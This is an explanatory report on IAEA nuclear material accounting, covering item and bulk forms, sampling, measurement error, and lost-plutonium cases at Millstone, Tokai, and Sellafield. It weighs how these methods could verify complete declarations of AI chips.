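# Item and bulk accounting in nuclear safeguards, and how well they fit AI chips

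## Safeguards, AI chips and the question of a complete declaration

Nuclear safeguards are the measures by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. States tell the agency what nuclear material they hold and where it is, and inspectors check. Under several recent proposals, states would similarly declare their AI chips, and an outside body would verify the declarations. An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for training or running AI models in data centres. How well the nuclear methods would work for chips depends on what those methods can establish about plutonium and uranium, and on what kind of object a chip is.

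### Who declares nuclear material, and who checks

The duty to declare comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Reactors and bombs use the same elements, uranium and plutonium, so the treaty lets states use them for peaceful purposes in return for an account of the material. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), Article III requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The five nuclear-weapon states under the treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such obligation. They offer the IAEA a list of facilities, and the agency chooses some of them to inspect. The United States and China would probably be the most important parties to any agreement on AI chips, and the NPT has never required either of them to make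 a full declaration.

For everyone else, the account opens with an initial report, an official statement of all the nuclear material under the agreement. It is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The IAEA builds an inventory for the state from this report and updates it with later reports of receipts, shipments and losses. Plant operators do the weighing, sampling and record-keeping, and a national authority collects their records and reports to the IAEA, which verifies the figures independently. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) describes this accountancy as the fundamental safeguards measure, with seals and cameras as important complements. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field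 in 2025, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

### How the ledger works

Nuclear accounts are kept by material balance area, because a single balance for a whole country would give an inspector little idea of where something had gone missing. An area can be inside or outside a plant, but it must be possible to determine how much nuclear material is in every transfer into or out of it and, when necessary, how much is inside it. A reactor with its fuel stores often forms one area, while a large processing plant may contain several.

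Suppose a storage pond for spent fuel held 90 fuel assemblies at the last stocktaking. An assembly is a bundle of fuel rods that stay together as one unit. Since then, 16 assemblies have arrived and 6 have left. The book inventory, meaning the last physical inventory plus receipts minus removals, is now 100. The physical inventory is what the staff find when they count or measure everything in the area, and IAEA inspectors verify it at the time or shortly afterwards. If the staff find 99 assemblies, somebody has to explain why one is missing. The IAEA's term for the difference between book and physical inventory is material unaccounted for (MUF).

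Real ledgers record plutonium in grams. Operators don't open a spent fuel assembly to weigh the plutonium inside it. They can estimate the amount from the reactor's operating history, and the IAEA's definition of a physical inventory allows for such derived estimates. An inspector can count the assemblies in a pond to check that they are all there, but the plutonium account still rests partly on calculation.

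To judge how much a gap matters, the IAEA uses the significant quantity. This is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which one cannot exclude the manufacture of a nuclear explosive. The IAEA's current values are:

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium (with less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
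| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

These figures allow for the material that a bomb-maker would lose in conversion and machining, so they are not critical masses (the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction). The quantities in the first three rows are much smaller because that material needs no further enrichment or irradiation before use in a weapon.

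### Item form and bulk form

Inspectors check the ledger differently depending on the physical form of the material. In the IAEA's definition, material is in item form as long as it "consists of individually identifiable units", such as a fuel assembly, a fuel pin or a drum. Bulk form covers liquid, gas and powder, as well as large numbers of small units, such as fuel pellets, that operators do not identify individually in the accounts.

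A fuel assembly is an item. It has its own identity in the records and stays in one piece as it goes into and out of the reactor, so an inspector can count it and check its number against a list. Plutonium nitrate, the acid solution that comes out of a reprocessing plant, is a bulk material and has to be measured. The operator measures the volume of liquid in the tank, takes a sample to find the concentration of plutonium, and multiplies the two. Both measurements carry some error, so the IAEA expects material unaccounted for (MUF) in a bulk area to differ from zero even when everybody is honest. In an area that holds only items, MUF should be zero, and any other figure points to a problem such as an accounting mistake.

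Whether nuclear material is in item or bulk form depends as much on its packaging as on its chemistry. Plutonium oxide powder in an identified, sealed drum is in item form, but it changes to bulk form once someone opens the drum and feeds the powder into a production line.

Plutonium crosses this boundary more than once. It begins as an item, forming inside a fuel assembly when uranium-238 captures neutrons in the reactor. The assembly then goes to a pond with the plutonium sealed inside. If the state reprocesses its spent fuel, the plant cuts up the assembly and dissolves it in acid to separate the plutonium from the waste, and the assembly's number no longer refers to anything. A conversion plant turns the solution into oxide powder, and a fuel factory mixes the powder with uranium oxide and presses it into pellets. Workers then seal the pellets into rods and build the rods into a new assembly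 with a new number.

| Stage | What contains the plutonium | Form | Time to metal weapon components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor and cooling pond | Irradiated fuel assembly | Item | 1–3 months |
| Reprocessing | Plutonium nitrate solution | Bulk | 1–3 weeks |
| Conversion | Plutonium oxide powder in process | Bulk | 1–3 weeks |
| Fuel fabrication | Loose mixed-oxide pellets | Bulk | 1–3 weeks |
| Finished fuel | Fresh mixed-oxide assembly | Item | 1–3 weeks |

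The last column gives the IAEA's estimates, which assume that the state already has tested conversion and manufacturing facilities and exclude the time for transport and final assembly. Fresh mixed-oxide fuel is an item, yet a state could turn it into weapon components within weeks. Material in item form is easier to account for but not necessarily less dangerous.

### Correctness and completeness

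A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Suppose the state with the pond declares its 100 assemblies, listing the identity, position and plutonium content of each, and inspectors confirm that every entry is true. The declaration is correct, but it is incomplete if the state owns a 101st assembly.

A careful count of the pond will show a surplus of one if the 101st assembly is there. If the assembly is in a building that the state has never mentioned, the ledger will still balance, because the assembly is missing from both the books and the count. Accounting can only check records against places that the inspectors already know about.

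Safeguards practice began with correctness. When the IAEA received a state's initial report, it first verified that the report was correct, according to an article in the agency's *Bulletin*. In 1991 the agency uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq, and in 1995, according to the US Department of Energy (2021), its Board reaffirmed that comprehensive agreements should cover both correctness and completeness. The IAEA (2013) says it has the right and the obligation to verify both under those agreements.

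The agency cannot always meet this obligation, and the wording of its annual conclusions reflects that. For 2025, according to elbalad.news' *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, the IAEA concluded for 75 states that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. For another 95 states with comprehensive agreements, it concluded only that *declared* nuclear material had. The agency was not yet prepared to rule out undeclared material in those 95 states, such as a 101st assembly, though it was not accusing them of having any.

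### What an AI chip is

An AI chip starts as a die, a rectangle of silicon that carries the circuits. The best-known AI chip is the H100, a data-centre accelerator from the American company Nvidia. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives its transistor count as 80 billion. The manufacturer mounts the die on a base next to stacks of fast memory, and together these form the package. Some newer packages contain two large dies that software treats as a single chip. The package goes onto a module, a circuit board with power circuitry and connectors.

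A typical H100 server holds eight such modules along with ordinary processors, network cards and cooling. Servers slide into racks, the tall cabinets that fill a data centre. In some newer designs, the whole rack works as one machine. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, links 72 accelerators in one rack.

Because of these layers, the number of chips in a hall depends on the unit being counted. Two honest people can report different totals if one counts dies and the other counts packages. A technician can also move a module from one server to another, so the contents of a server can change. Nuclear safeguards also required a decision about where accounting starts. The full procedures do not apply to ore in a mine and begin only when uranium is pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment. A chip declaration would need its own starting point, perhaps the finished die, the tested package or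 the working module.

A count of packages is also a poor measure of computing power, because an old accelerator and a new one each count as one. Analysts therefore convert mixed stocks into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power. A thousand chips that each run twice as fast as an H100 make 2,000 H100-equivalents. The unit serves roughly the same purpose as grams of plutonium in the pond's ledger, but it is less consistent than the gram, because the ratio between two chips varies with the number format used in the calculation and with whether the task is limited by the arithmetic circuits or the memory.

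### Why anyone would want every chip declared

Export control is already a reason to seek a complete declaration of AI chips. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and again in October 2023, using performance thresholds to define which chips were covered. Ansari points out that such controls assume someone can verify who uses a chip after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but do not provide a way to do either. An exporter's paperwork covers the first buyer, while a declaration of where every chip is now would help an inspector trace chips beyond that sale.

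The other reason is still hypothetical. The proposals in Ansari's survey include an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA, a chip agreement modelled on the NPT, and a mechanism for pausing AI development worldwide that would use chip registries. A chip registry is a record, held by a regulator or treaty body, of each chip's identity, owner and location.

These proposals focus on hardware because data and algorithms are easy to copy, while large-scale training needs a great deal of physical equipment. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, adds that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. The board lists the total number of AI chips in use among the things that outsiders could verify, but warns that chips could be smuggled away before they reach a secure site.

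No state has such a system today. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures for the computing power they use, and that none has set up an independent technical means of checking them. Even with a good check of those figures, a government that had agreed to limit AI training could break the limit on chips it had never declared and still pass every inspection of the declared ones.

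Every AI chip leaves the factory as a separate, solid object with a serial number, while plutonium is sometimes held in tanks and pipes. This suggests that a complete declaration should be easier to verify for chips. But chips also trade on an open resale market and, unlike plutonium, emit no radiation that a detector could pick up, which suggests the opposite.

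## How discrete nuclear items are counted and checked

Most reactors and fuel stores contain nuclear material only as items, and inspectors verify it largely by counting them. The usual example is the light-water reactor, in which ordinary water cools the fuel. By the mid-1980s, the IAEA had more safeguards experience with these reactors than with any other major type of facility (IAEA, 1985). A light-water reactor typically runs for 12 to 18 months and then shuts down for about six weeks while workers replace between a fifth and a third of the fuel assemblies. Inspectors try to do their main count during this shutdown because the reactor vessel is open and they can see the fuel inside.

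### From the list to the count

The operator prepares an itemised list of the assemblies, arranged by location: the fresh fuel store, the reactor core and the spent fuel pond. Before looking at any fuel, inspectors check the sums in the accounts and compare the accounts with shipping documents, the state's reports to the IAEA and the plant's operating records. According to an early article in the IAEA's *Bulletin*, operating records are useful because a chart recorder showing that the reactor has run without a break since the last inspection makes it easier to believe the operator's statement that no fuel has gone into or out of the core.

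After the audit, the inspectors have their own figure for how many assemblies should be there, and they check it by counting. In the fresh-fuel store, they also compare the serial numbers on the assemblies with independent data. They count the fuel in the core after refuelling and before workers close the vessel. Where a site has several reactors, an operator could borrow an assembly from one unit to replace a missing one in another, so the inspectors either count all the units at the same time or monitor the others closely with seals and cameras.

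Counting is harder at reactors that refuel while running, such as the Canadian CANDU type. Their fuel comes in small bundles, and a spent-fuel pond may hold tens of thousands of them. Some bundles hide others from view, and the water is sometimes murky, so inspectors depend more on cameras and on radiation detectors that count each bundle as it leaves the core.

A serial number helps only if the object it is engraved on stays intact. Manufacturers engrave the number on the fuel assembly, but the plutonium is in the rods. The IAEA accepted engraved numbers as identification for assemblies whose welded design made them difficult to take apart. It did not consider the numbers reliable for assemblies that workers could easily dismantle to exchange the rods, so it used more detailed accounting for those.

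### Dummies, missing rods and small removals

An inspector who has counted an assembly and read its number knows that an object of the right shape is in the right place. It could still be a dummy, or real fuel with some of the rods replaced. Inspectors therefore measure a random sample of the items on the list. The IAEA calls a statistically significant gap between the declared amount and the measured amount a defect, and it distinguishes three sizes:

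| Defect | What is wrong with the item | How inspectors can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Gross | All or most of the declared material is gone | Counting, plus a simple radiation test to expose dummies |
| Partial | Some fraction is gone, such as a group of rods | Neutron or gamma-ray measurement of the whole item |
| Bias | Only a small fraction is gone, perhaps from many items | Laboratory analysis of a sample of the material |

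The methods differ in precision. Nuclear Engineering International, describing the equipment of the 1990s, put the uncertainty at 1–10% for neutron and gamma-ray measurements and 0.1–1% for laboratory analysis. A diverter who takes 2% of the powder from each of many drums could therefore go undetected by many of the portable neutron and gamma-ray instruments. Laboratory analysis would have a good chance of detecting the loss, but it is slower, so inspectors use it on fewer items.

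The simplest way to detect dummy spent fuel is to look for Cerenkov radiation, the blue glow that fast electrons from irradiated fuel produce in the water around the rods. An inspector stands above the pond and looks straight down through a viewer that amplifies the ultraviolet part of the glow. Real spent fuel is bright in the gaps beside the rods, and an object that has never been in a reactor does not show this pattern. The inspector can use the viewer with the lights on and without moving the fuel.

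The glow is too weak to use if the fuel spent little time in the reactor or has cooled for many years. In those cases, or when the water is murky, inspectors can lower a gamma-ray detector into the pond and hold it over the assembly. If the fuel has cooled for more than four years, they look for caesium-137, which forms when uranium and plutonium atoms split. They compare the reading with one taken over the gap next to the assembly, to make sure the radiation isn't coming from a neighbouring assembly.

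These tests can show that an object is spent fuel, but they are less useful for showing that all its rods are present. For that, the IAEA has a ring-shaped instrument, the Passive Gamma Emission Tomography system, which surrounds the assembly under water and produces an image of the radiation coming from inside it. According to the IAEA, it can detect the removal of a single rod. Laboratory analysis isn't possible at this stage because the rods stay sealed until a reprocessing plant dissolves them. The sealing also limits theft, because a thief who doesn't cut a rod open has to take at least one whole rod.

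### How many assemblies to measure

The size of the sample depends on how many items a diverter would have to falsify. The IAEA's basic formula is

n = N(1 − β^(1/d)), rounded up to a whole number.

Here N is the number of items on the list, n is the number to measure, d is the number of items a diverter would have to empty to obtain the quantity of concern, and β is the accepted chance of missing all of those emptied items.

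If inspectors choose n of N items at random, each falsified item has a 1 − n/N chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all d falsified items are left out is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. It is approximate because each item drawn slightly changes the odds for the next, but the difference is negligible on a list of 1,000 items.

Suppose a store holds 1,000 spent assemblies from large pressurised-water reactors, the commonest kind of light-water reactor. One such assembly starts out with roughly half a tonne of uranium, and plutonium makes up around 1% of the heavy metal by the time it leaves the reactor. That is 4 or 5 kg, so two assemblies contain about one significant quantity (8 kg) and d is 2. Boiling-water reactors use much smaller assemblies, and a diverter would need about five. The IAEA commonly works with detection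 probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%, which give these sample sizes:

| Intended chance of detection | Measurements if d = 2 | Measurements if d = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 106 | 44 |
| 50% | 293 | 130 |
| 90% | 684 | 370 |

With the larger assemblies, two out of 1,000 are enough for a bomb, so inspectors must measure more than two-thirds of the store for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the two dummies. A random sample of 50 would give them only about a 10% chance.

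Sampling works much better when the diverter has to take many items. Suppose a diverter must take 100 small bundles to get one significant quantity, from a pond that holds 20,000. Inspectors need 456 measurements for a 90% chance of detecting this, fewer than for the store of 1,000 assemblies, even though the pond holds 20 times as many items. Sampling would have the same advantage with AI chips if a violation that mattered required thousands of them.

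All these figures assume the instrument never makes a mistake. If it recognises a dummy only 90% of the time, an inspector who measures 684 of the 1,000 assemblies has about an 85% chance of detecting the diversion. The choice of instrument also depends on how the diverter might spread the removals. If he takes a quarter of the rods from each assembly, he has to tamper with eight assemblies to get as much material as he would from two whole ones. A sample of 251 would include at least one of the eight with 90% probability, but a viewer that can only distinguish fuel from dummies would probably not detect the missing rods. The IAEA therefore divides the sample among several methods, using a quick test for most items and the most precise measurement for a few.

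### Seals, cameras and the months between visits

When inspectors measure an assembly, they verify it only for that day. The operator could remove it the following week, and inspectors can't measure hundreds of assemblies every month. They therefore use seals and cameras to maintain continuity of knowledge, which means unbroken assurance that an item has not changed since they checked it.

A seal joins two parts of a container or cover so that opening it leaves evidence, but it doesn't lock them. Some of the IAEA's seals are single-use, with a unique number and unique markings on the body. Others are electronic and record every opening and closing of a loop of optical fibre. The inspector has to examine the loop and the container as well as the seal, because someone could reach the contents without breaking the seal. At a light-water reactor, inspectors can seal the missile shield, the heavy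 cover over the reactor vessel, so that they don't have to recount the core until the next refuelling.

The pond is in regular use, so inspectors watch it with cameras instead. Spent fuel is so radioactive that anyone moving an assembly out of the building needs a massive shielded container, and according to the IAEA article, removal without one was not a credible possibility. If the interval between pictures is shorter than the time a removal takes, the camera should therefore catch the container. When inspectors return, they check every container in the pictures against the operator's shipping records. With these aids, the agency needed about six inspections a year at a light-water reactor, and usually 10 to 15 person-days.

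Cameras fail, lights go out and workers break seals by accident. After any of these events, inspectors no longer know that the earlier count still holds, even though the event doesn't prove that anyone has taken fuel. They have to count again and measure a random sample of the fuel. This is inconvenient in a pond and much harder once workers have welded spent fuel into a canister for long-term storage. Where re-measurement would be difficult, the IAEA normally applies two containment or surveillance measures, so that inspectors can still rely on the earlier count if one fails.

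### A correct count and a calculated quantity

Even if every assembly is present, genuine and undisturbed, the plutonium figure listed for each one is still an estimate based on the reactor's operating history. The estimate starts from the uranium that the fuel factory measured when it made the assembly. Inspectors can check whether the reactor's recorded output is consistent with the declared figure, and they can compare the radiation from an assembly with what a model predicts. The IAEA noted that the actual amount in a spent assembly becomes known only after a reprocessing plant has dissolved it. A country that stores its spent fuel without reprocessing it may never make that measurement.

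A correct count of assemblies can therefore accompany a wrong figure for the plutonium in them. If each of the 1,000 assemblies held about 4 kg and the calculation were 1% too low, the accounts would omit about 40 kg of plutonium, or five significant quantities. The error could also be deliberate. In one diversion route that the IAEA considered, an operator produces extra plutonium by putting uranium rods into the guide tubes, which are hollow tubes that run through an assembly between the fuel rods. The number of assemblies and the numbers engraved on them would stay the same. Inspectors would look for signs such as an unreported shutdown.

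An honest error does little harm while the fuel stays intact. The extra 40 kg is still inside the same assemblies, and nobody can remove it without taking assemblies or rods, which inspectors check for. The error starts to matter when a plant cuts up the fuel, because the accounts must then depend on weights and volumes instead of a count.

### Lost fuel at Millstone and Vermont Yankee

Operators can also lose track of fuel when no one is trying to divert it. In November 2000, the operator of the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that it could not account for two spent fuel rods from Unit 1. It had found the discrepancy while reconciling old fuel records as part of decommissioning the reactor.

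Almost 30 years earlier, in 1972, workers had taken an assembly apart for inspection. When they put it back together in 1974, they left out two of its rods. The rods were now separate items in a pool full of assemblies, and the plant failed to keep proper track of them. According to the NRC (2002), the operator concluded that someone had most likely cut them into segments and sent them to a low-level radioactive waste site with other irradiated hardware, sometime between March 1985 and December 1992. The rods had probably been gone for at least eight years by the time the operator noticed.

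The NRC noted in its enforcement letter that the plant's annual physical inventories had not identified the problem, and that the company found it only through a comprehensive inventory in which it physically checked the material against all its records. The annual checks probably failed because they started from the current records of what should be in the pool, so nobody would look for a rod that was no longer in those records.

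Nobody recovered the rods. The NRC described the company's investigation as thorough and accepted that it had accounted for all the other fuel at Unit 1, but proposed a fine of $288,000. Dominion, the plant's new owner, did not contest the fine and announced that the previous owner would reimburse it (Dominion, 2002). In April 2004, the NRC was still considering what the consequences would be if the rods were at waste sites in Barnwell, South Carolina, or Hanford, Washington (NRC, 2004).

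That same year, the Vermont Yankee plant reported that pieces of spent fuel rod were missing. In this case, workers later found the pieces in the plant's own pool. The fuel had again become separated from its assembly, and the plant's records did not show its correct location.

After the discovery at Vermont Yankee, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how nuclear plants controlled their spent fuel. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2005) described that control as uneven and named a third plant, Humboldt Bay in California, that had reported missing fuel in 2004. GAO also faulted the NRC, testifying to Congress the following month that the agency needed to do more to ensure that plants controlled their spent fuel effectively, including work on its inspection procedures.

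None of these losses came near a significant quantity, and they concern the accounts of American companies and their national regulator rather than a failed IAEA inspection. They are still a fair test of item accounting, because the operators had strong reasons to know where their fuel was. The operators kept track of whole assemblies well, since these are large, but lost parts that workers had removed from them. Records of AI chips that listed only whole servers would have the same weakness when technicians removed modules for repair.

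### What a sample of the list leaves untested

Inspectors who raise their chance of detection from 50% to 90% check the operator's list more thoroughly, but they still select assemblies only from that list. Measuring all 1,000 could make them almost certain that the listed assemblies are as declared, but it would not reveal an unlisted assembly in another building.

The IAEA acknowledged in 1985 that its agreements with NPT states set out no specific procedure for verifying that the initial inventory was complete. Inspectors could, however, check that the facilities open to them were not exchanging nuclear material with secret ones. Item accounting helps with this because an assembly from a hidden factory would appear as a surplus in the count, and one sent to a hidden reprocessing plant would appear as a shortage. Both checks work only if the fuel passes through a building that inspectors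 already visit.

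## How bulk nuclear material is balanced, and the error that remains

Once a reprocessing plant has dissolved its spent fuel, inspectors have no assemblies left to count, so they check a balance of measured amounts. Fuel factories and uranium enrichment plants keep the same kind of balance. At the largest reprocessing plants, the combined measurement error is many times the 8 kg of plutonium that counts as a significant quantity.

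### One year's balance at a reprocessing plant

Operators calculate material unaccounted for (MUF) over the period between two stocktakings, usually a year:

MUF = (opening inventory + receipts − removals) − closing inventory

The part in brackets is the book inventory. If MUF is positive, the staff found less material than the book inventory lists. If it is negative, they found more, which the IAEA calls a gain.

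The figures below are for an imaginary plant that dissolves 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, the design capacity of the Rokkasho plant in northern Japan. About 1% of the fuel is plutonium, so the plant handles about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year.

| Term | Where the figure comes from | Plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| Opening inventory | Last year's stocktaking | 300 kg |
| Receipts | Measurements of dissolved fuel in the input tank | 8,000 kg |
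| Removals as product | Measurements of purified plutonium solution | 7,890 kg |
| Removals as waste | Estimates for scrap metal and liquid waste | 60 kg |
| Book inventory | 300 + 8,000 − 7,890 − 60 | 350 kg |
| Closing inventory | This year's stocktaking | 320 kg |
| MUF | 350 − 320 | 30 kg |

The dissolved fuel flows first into the input tank. A reprocessing plant makes its first high-accuracy measurement there, according to *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009).

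Instruments measure the volume of each batch by blowing air through thin tubes that dip into the liquid. The pressure needed to push bubbles out of a tube depends on the liquid's depth and density, and an earlier calibration of the tank converts depth into litres. A laboratory then measures the plutonium concentration in a sample.

The next stages separate the plutonium from the uranium and the waste, and an evaporator concentrates the plutonium solution. The operator measures this product as it leaves and estimates how much plutonium has gone into the waste. To take stock, the staff stop the process, wash as much material as they can out of the equipment and measure what they have. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, Lyman (2005) writes that this takes about a week in a large plant, including time to investigate any anomalies. Edwin Lyman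 is a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, and a long-standing critic of safeguards at these plants.

### Why the balance almost never comes to zero

The imaginary plant is missing 30 kg, nearly four significant quantities, but an honest operator could easily report such a figure. One reason is measurement error, which has random and systematic parts.

Random error varies from one measurement to the next. If the plant measures its 8,000 kg in 200 batches of 40 kg, with a random error of 1%, each measurement is typically wrong by 0.4 kg. Some measurements are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel, and the year's total is typically wrong by only about 6 kg (0.4 × √200). Systematic error is the same in every measurement. If a badly calibrated tank makes every batch look 1% too large, the errors add up to 80 kg, and measuring more batches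 doesn't reduce them.

Rokkasho's input tank had a fault of this kind. Its designers had put sheaths around the dip tubes to keep them steady. Tests before the plant took in any spent fuel showed that air was collecting under the sheaths and distorting the pressure readings. The operator had to cut the sheaths away at great cost, even though engineers had already built an exact copy of the tank to study how well it measured.

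Some plutonium also stays behind in the equipment. Powder sticks to surfaces and collects in cracks and corners, and liquid remains in pipes, pumps and evaporators. Safeguards specialists call this hold-up. The material is still in the plant, but if the staff can't measure it, the closing inventory will be too low and MUF will rise. Each year's opening inventory is the previous year's closing inventory, so any more plutonium that gets stuck the following year will produce a new MUF for that year.

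Waste is difficult to measure because it is so uneven. After the acid has dissolved the fuel, the plant is left with hulls, the chopped lengths of metal tube that held it, and a little plutonium remains on them. At Rokkasho, detectors count the neutrons that come from curium, another element in spent fuel. The operator and inspectors then estimate the plutonium from the ratio between the two elements in the dissolved fuel. This assumes that the ratio is the same in the hulls, which Ehinger and Johnson describe as a matter of continuing discussion. At a small German plant in Karlsruhe, the operator filtered samples before analysing them and so failed to measure the plutonium in undissolved particles, which went into the waste. (A chip factory has a comparable uncertainty in its yield, the share of its chips that work.)

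The plant's figures may also disagree with its suppliers'. If the sender's records give 100 kg of uranium for a drum and the receiver measures 95 kg, the shipper/receiver difference is 5 kg. With spent fuel, the difference can be large because the shipper's figure is only a calculated estimate. Studies of these differences at the Tokai reprocessing plant in Japan found biases specific to each reactor type. The IAEA tests shipper/receiver differences separately from MUF, but an error can move from one to the other. If the receiver entered 100 kg in the books without measuring the drum, the missing 5 kg would appear later as MUF.

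### How large an honest error can be

Before they treat a MUF as suspicious, inspectors need to know how large it could be through measurement error alone. They use σMUF, the standard deviation of MUF, which combines the uncertainties in all four terms of the balance. If the errors are independent, the formula is

σMUF = √(σ²opening + σ²receipts + σ²removals + σ²closing)

If no material has been diverted, a plant's MUF should fall within one σMUF of zero about two-thirds of the time, and within two about 95% of the time. Because the formula squares the errors before adding them, the total depends mostly on the largest one. Errors of 80 kg and 20 kg combine to 82 kg, so an operator gains very little by reducing the smaller one.

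The IAEA publishes the σMUF that it expects for each type of plant, as a percentage of the material in the balance:

| Type of plant or store | Expected σMUF |
|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% |
| Reprocessing, uranium balance | 0.8% |
| Reprocessing, plutonium balance | 1% |
| Separate scrap store | 4% |
| Separate waste store | 25% |

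The IAEA established these values in the 1970s from operating experience and considers them achievable in normal operation, though a particular plant may do better or worse. For the imaginary plant, 1% of 8,000 kg gives a σMUF of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the missing 30 kg is well within the normal range.

### How much could go missing unnoticed

Inspectors have to decide how large MUF must be before they raise an alarm. A lower threshold detects more diversions but also causes more false alarms. If they accept a false alarm 5% of the time, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above zero, or 132 kg at this plant.

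Someone who removed exactly 132 kg would have an even chance of escaping detection, because measurement error is as likely to push MUF below the threshold as above it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations. The total is 3.29 σMUF, which is 263 kg or about 33 significant quantities. The chances for smaller losses are:

| Plutonium removed in the year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
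|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 40 kg | 5 | 13% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16.5 | 50% |
| 200 kg | 25 | 80% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

The annual balance gives inspectors almost no information about the loss of a single bomb's worth of plutonium. The chance of an alarm is 6% if that much is missing, compared with 5% if nothing is. To detect an 8 kg loss with 95% probability, the plant would need a σMUF of 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of its yearly plutonium. Losses are even harder to detect if false alarms are limited to 1%, which the IAEA's glossary gives as an example. A loss would then have to reach about 318 kg to be detected with 95% probability.

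Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this argument in a 1990 paper on whether IAEA safeguards at bulk-handling plants were effective. According to Lyman, Miller estimated that the detectable loss at Rokkasho would be 246 kg, using the same 1% error and multiplier of 3.29. His result implies about 7,480 kg of plutonium a year instead of 8,000 kg, which accounts for the whole difference from 263 kg. Both calculations assume that the operator closes the balance only once a year.

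The IAEA's goal of detecting the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium within a month is much more demanding. The agency once also had a weaker standard, based on what measurements could realistically detect and calculated with the same formula Miller used. Its revised 1991 criteria did not mention that standard. Some people saw the change as an attempt to tighten safeguards, but Lyman suggested that it could also be a way to conceal how poorly material accountancy performed.

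### Missing plutonium at Tokai

Several plants at Tokai in Japan have had trouble with their plutonium accounts. One of them, a mixed-oxide fuel factory, started up in 1988. Its operator, PNC, soon noticed an unusual amount of powder sticking inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets where staff handle plutonium. PNC worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States on a system to measure the powder without opening the gloveboxes, but its measurements had an uncertainty of about 15%.

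By 1994 the factory's MUF had grown to about 69 kg. Even if all of it was in the gloveboxes, a 15% error in measuring it would be about 10 kg, so the IAEA could not exclude the diversion of a significant quantity. It wanted PNC to cut open the gloveboxes, remove the powder and analyse it. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, an American campaign group, made the discrepancy public in 1994. PNC then shut the factory and spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing gloveboxes. In November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kg. Most of the missing plutonium had apparently never left the factory, but it took the IAEA years to confirm this.

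Fuel scrap at Tokai caused a similar difficulty. Press reports in the mid-1990s put the plutonium in it at 100–150 kg, much of it in impure material that portable instruments measured badly. The measurement error was about 10% at best, or 15 kg for 150 kg of plutonium, so a loss would have to reach about 49 kg for a 95% chance of detection. The IAEA asked PNC to purify the scrap and make it uniform so that a laboratory could analyse it accurately, and in 1998 the agency announced a five-year programme to do this.

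The reprocessing plant at Tokai had a larger discrepancy. In January 2003, Japan disclosed that since the plant began operating in 1977, it had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the reactors' figures indicated. The shortfall was nearly 3% of the plutonium that had gone through the plant. A few months later, Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to decay into americium and 12 kg to plutonium in the hulls, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman questioned how Japan could be so precise, because the amounts in waste and hulls are hard to measure.

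The remaining 59 kg was a little under 1% of the plant's total plutonium, so it could easily have been an honest error. But it was also more than seven significant quantities, and the accounts alone could not rule out that someone had taken it.

Operators can also underestimate how much material is in the equipment. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) describes a closed fuel factory at Cadarache in France. Its former operator had estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained in the gloveboxes. Workers collected 22 kg during the clean-up, and the French Atomic Energy Commission thought the total might reach 39 kg. If it did, the factory would have held about 31 kg more than the operator had estimated, and someone could have removed part of that excess without the amount left falling below the estimate.

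### The leak at Sellafield

An accident at THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, showed how slowly material accounting can reveal a real loss. A pipe that fed one of the plant's two input tanks leaked for about nine months before staff found it in 2005. By then, 83.4 cubic metres of dissolved fuel had leaked inside the plant. It contained about 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium, or nearly 24 significant quantities.

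Several safety instruments were faulty, and the first sign of the leak came from the plant's accounts. In March 2005, about eight months after the leak began, safeguards staff at the operator, BNFL, noticed an abnormal shipper/receiver difference. Confirming the leak took another month. The loss was probably harder to recognise because the fuel escaped before it reached the input tank. The accountants were therefore comparing the tank measurements with the reactors' calculated figures, which are often wrong even when nothing has leaked.

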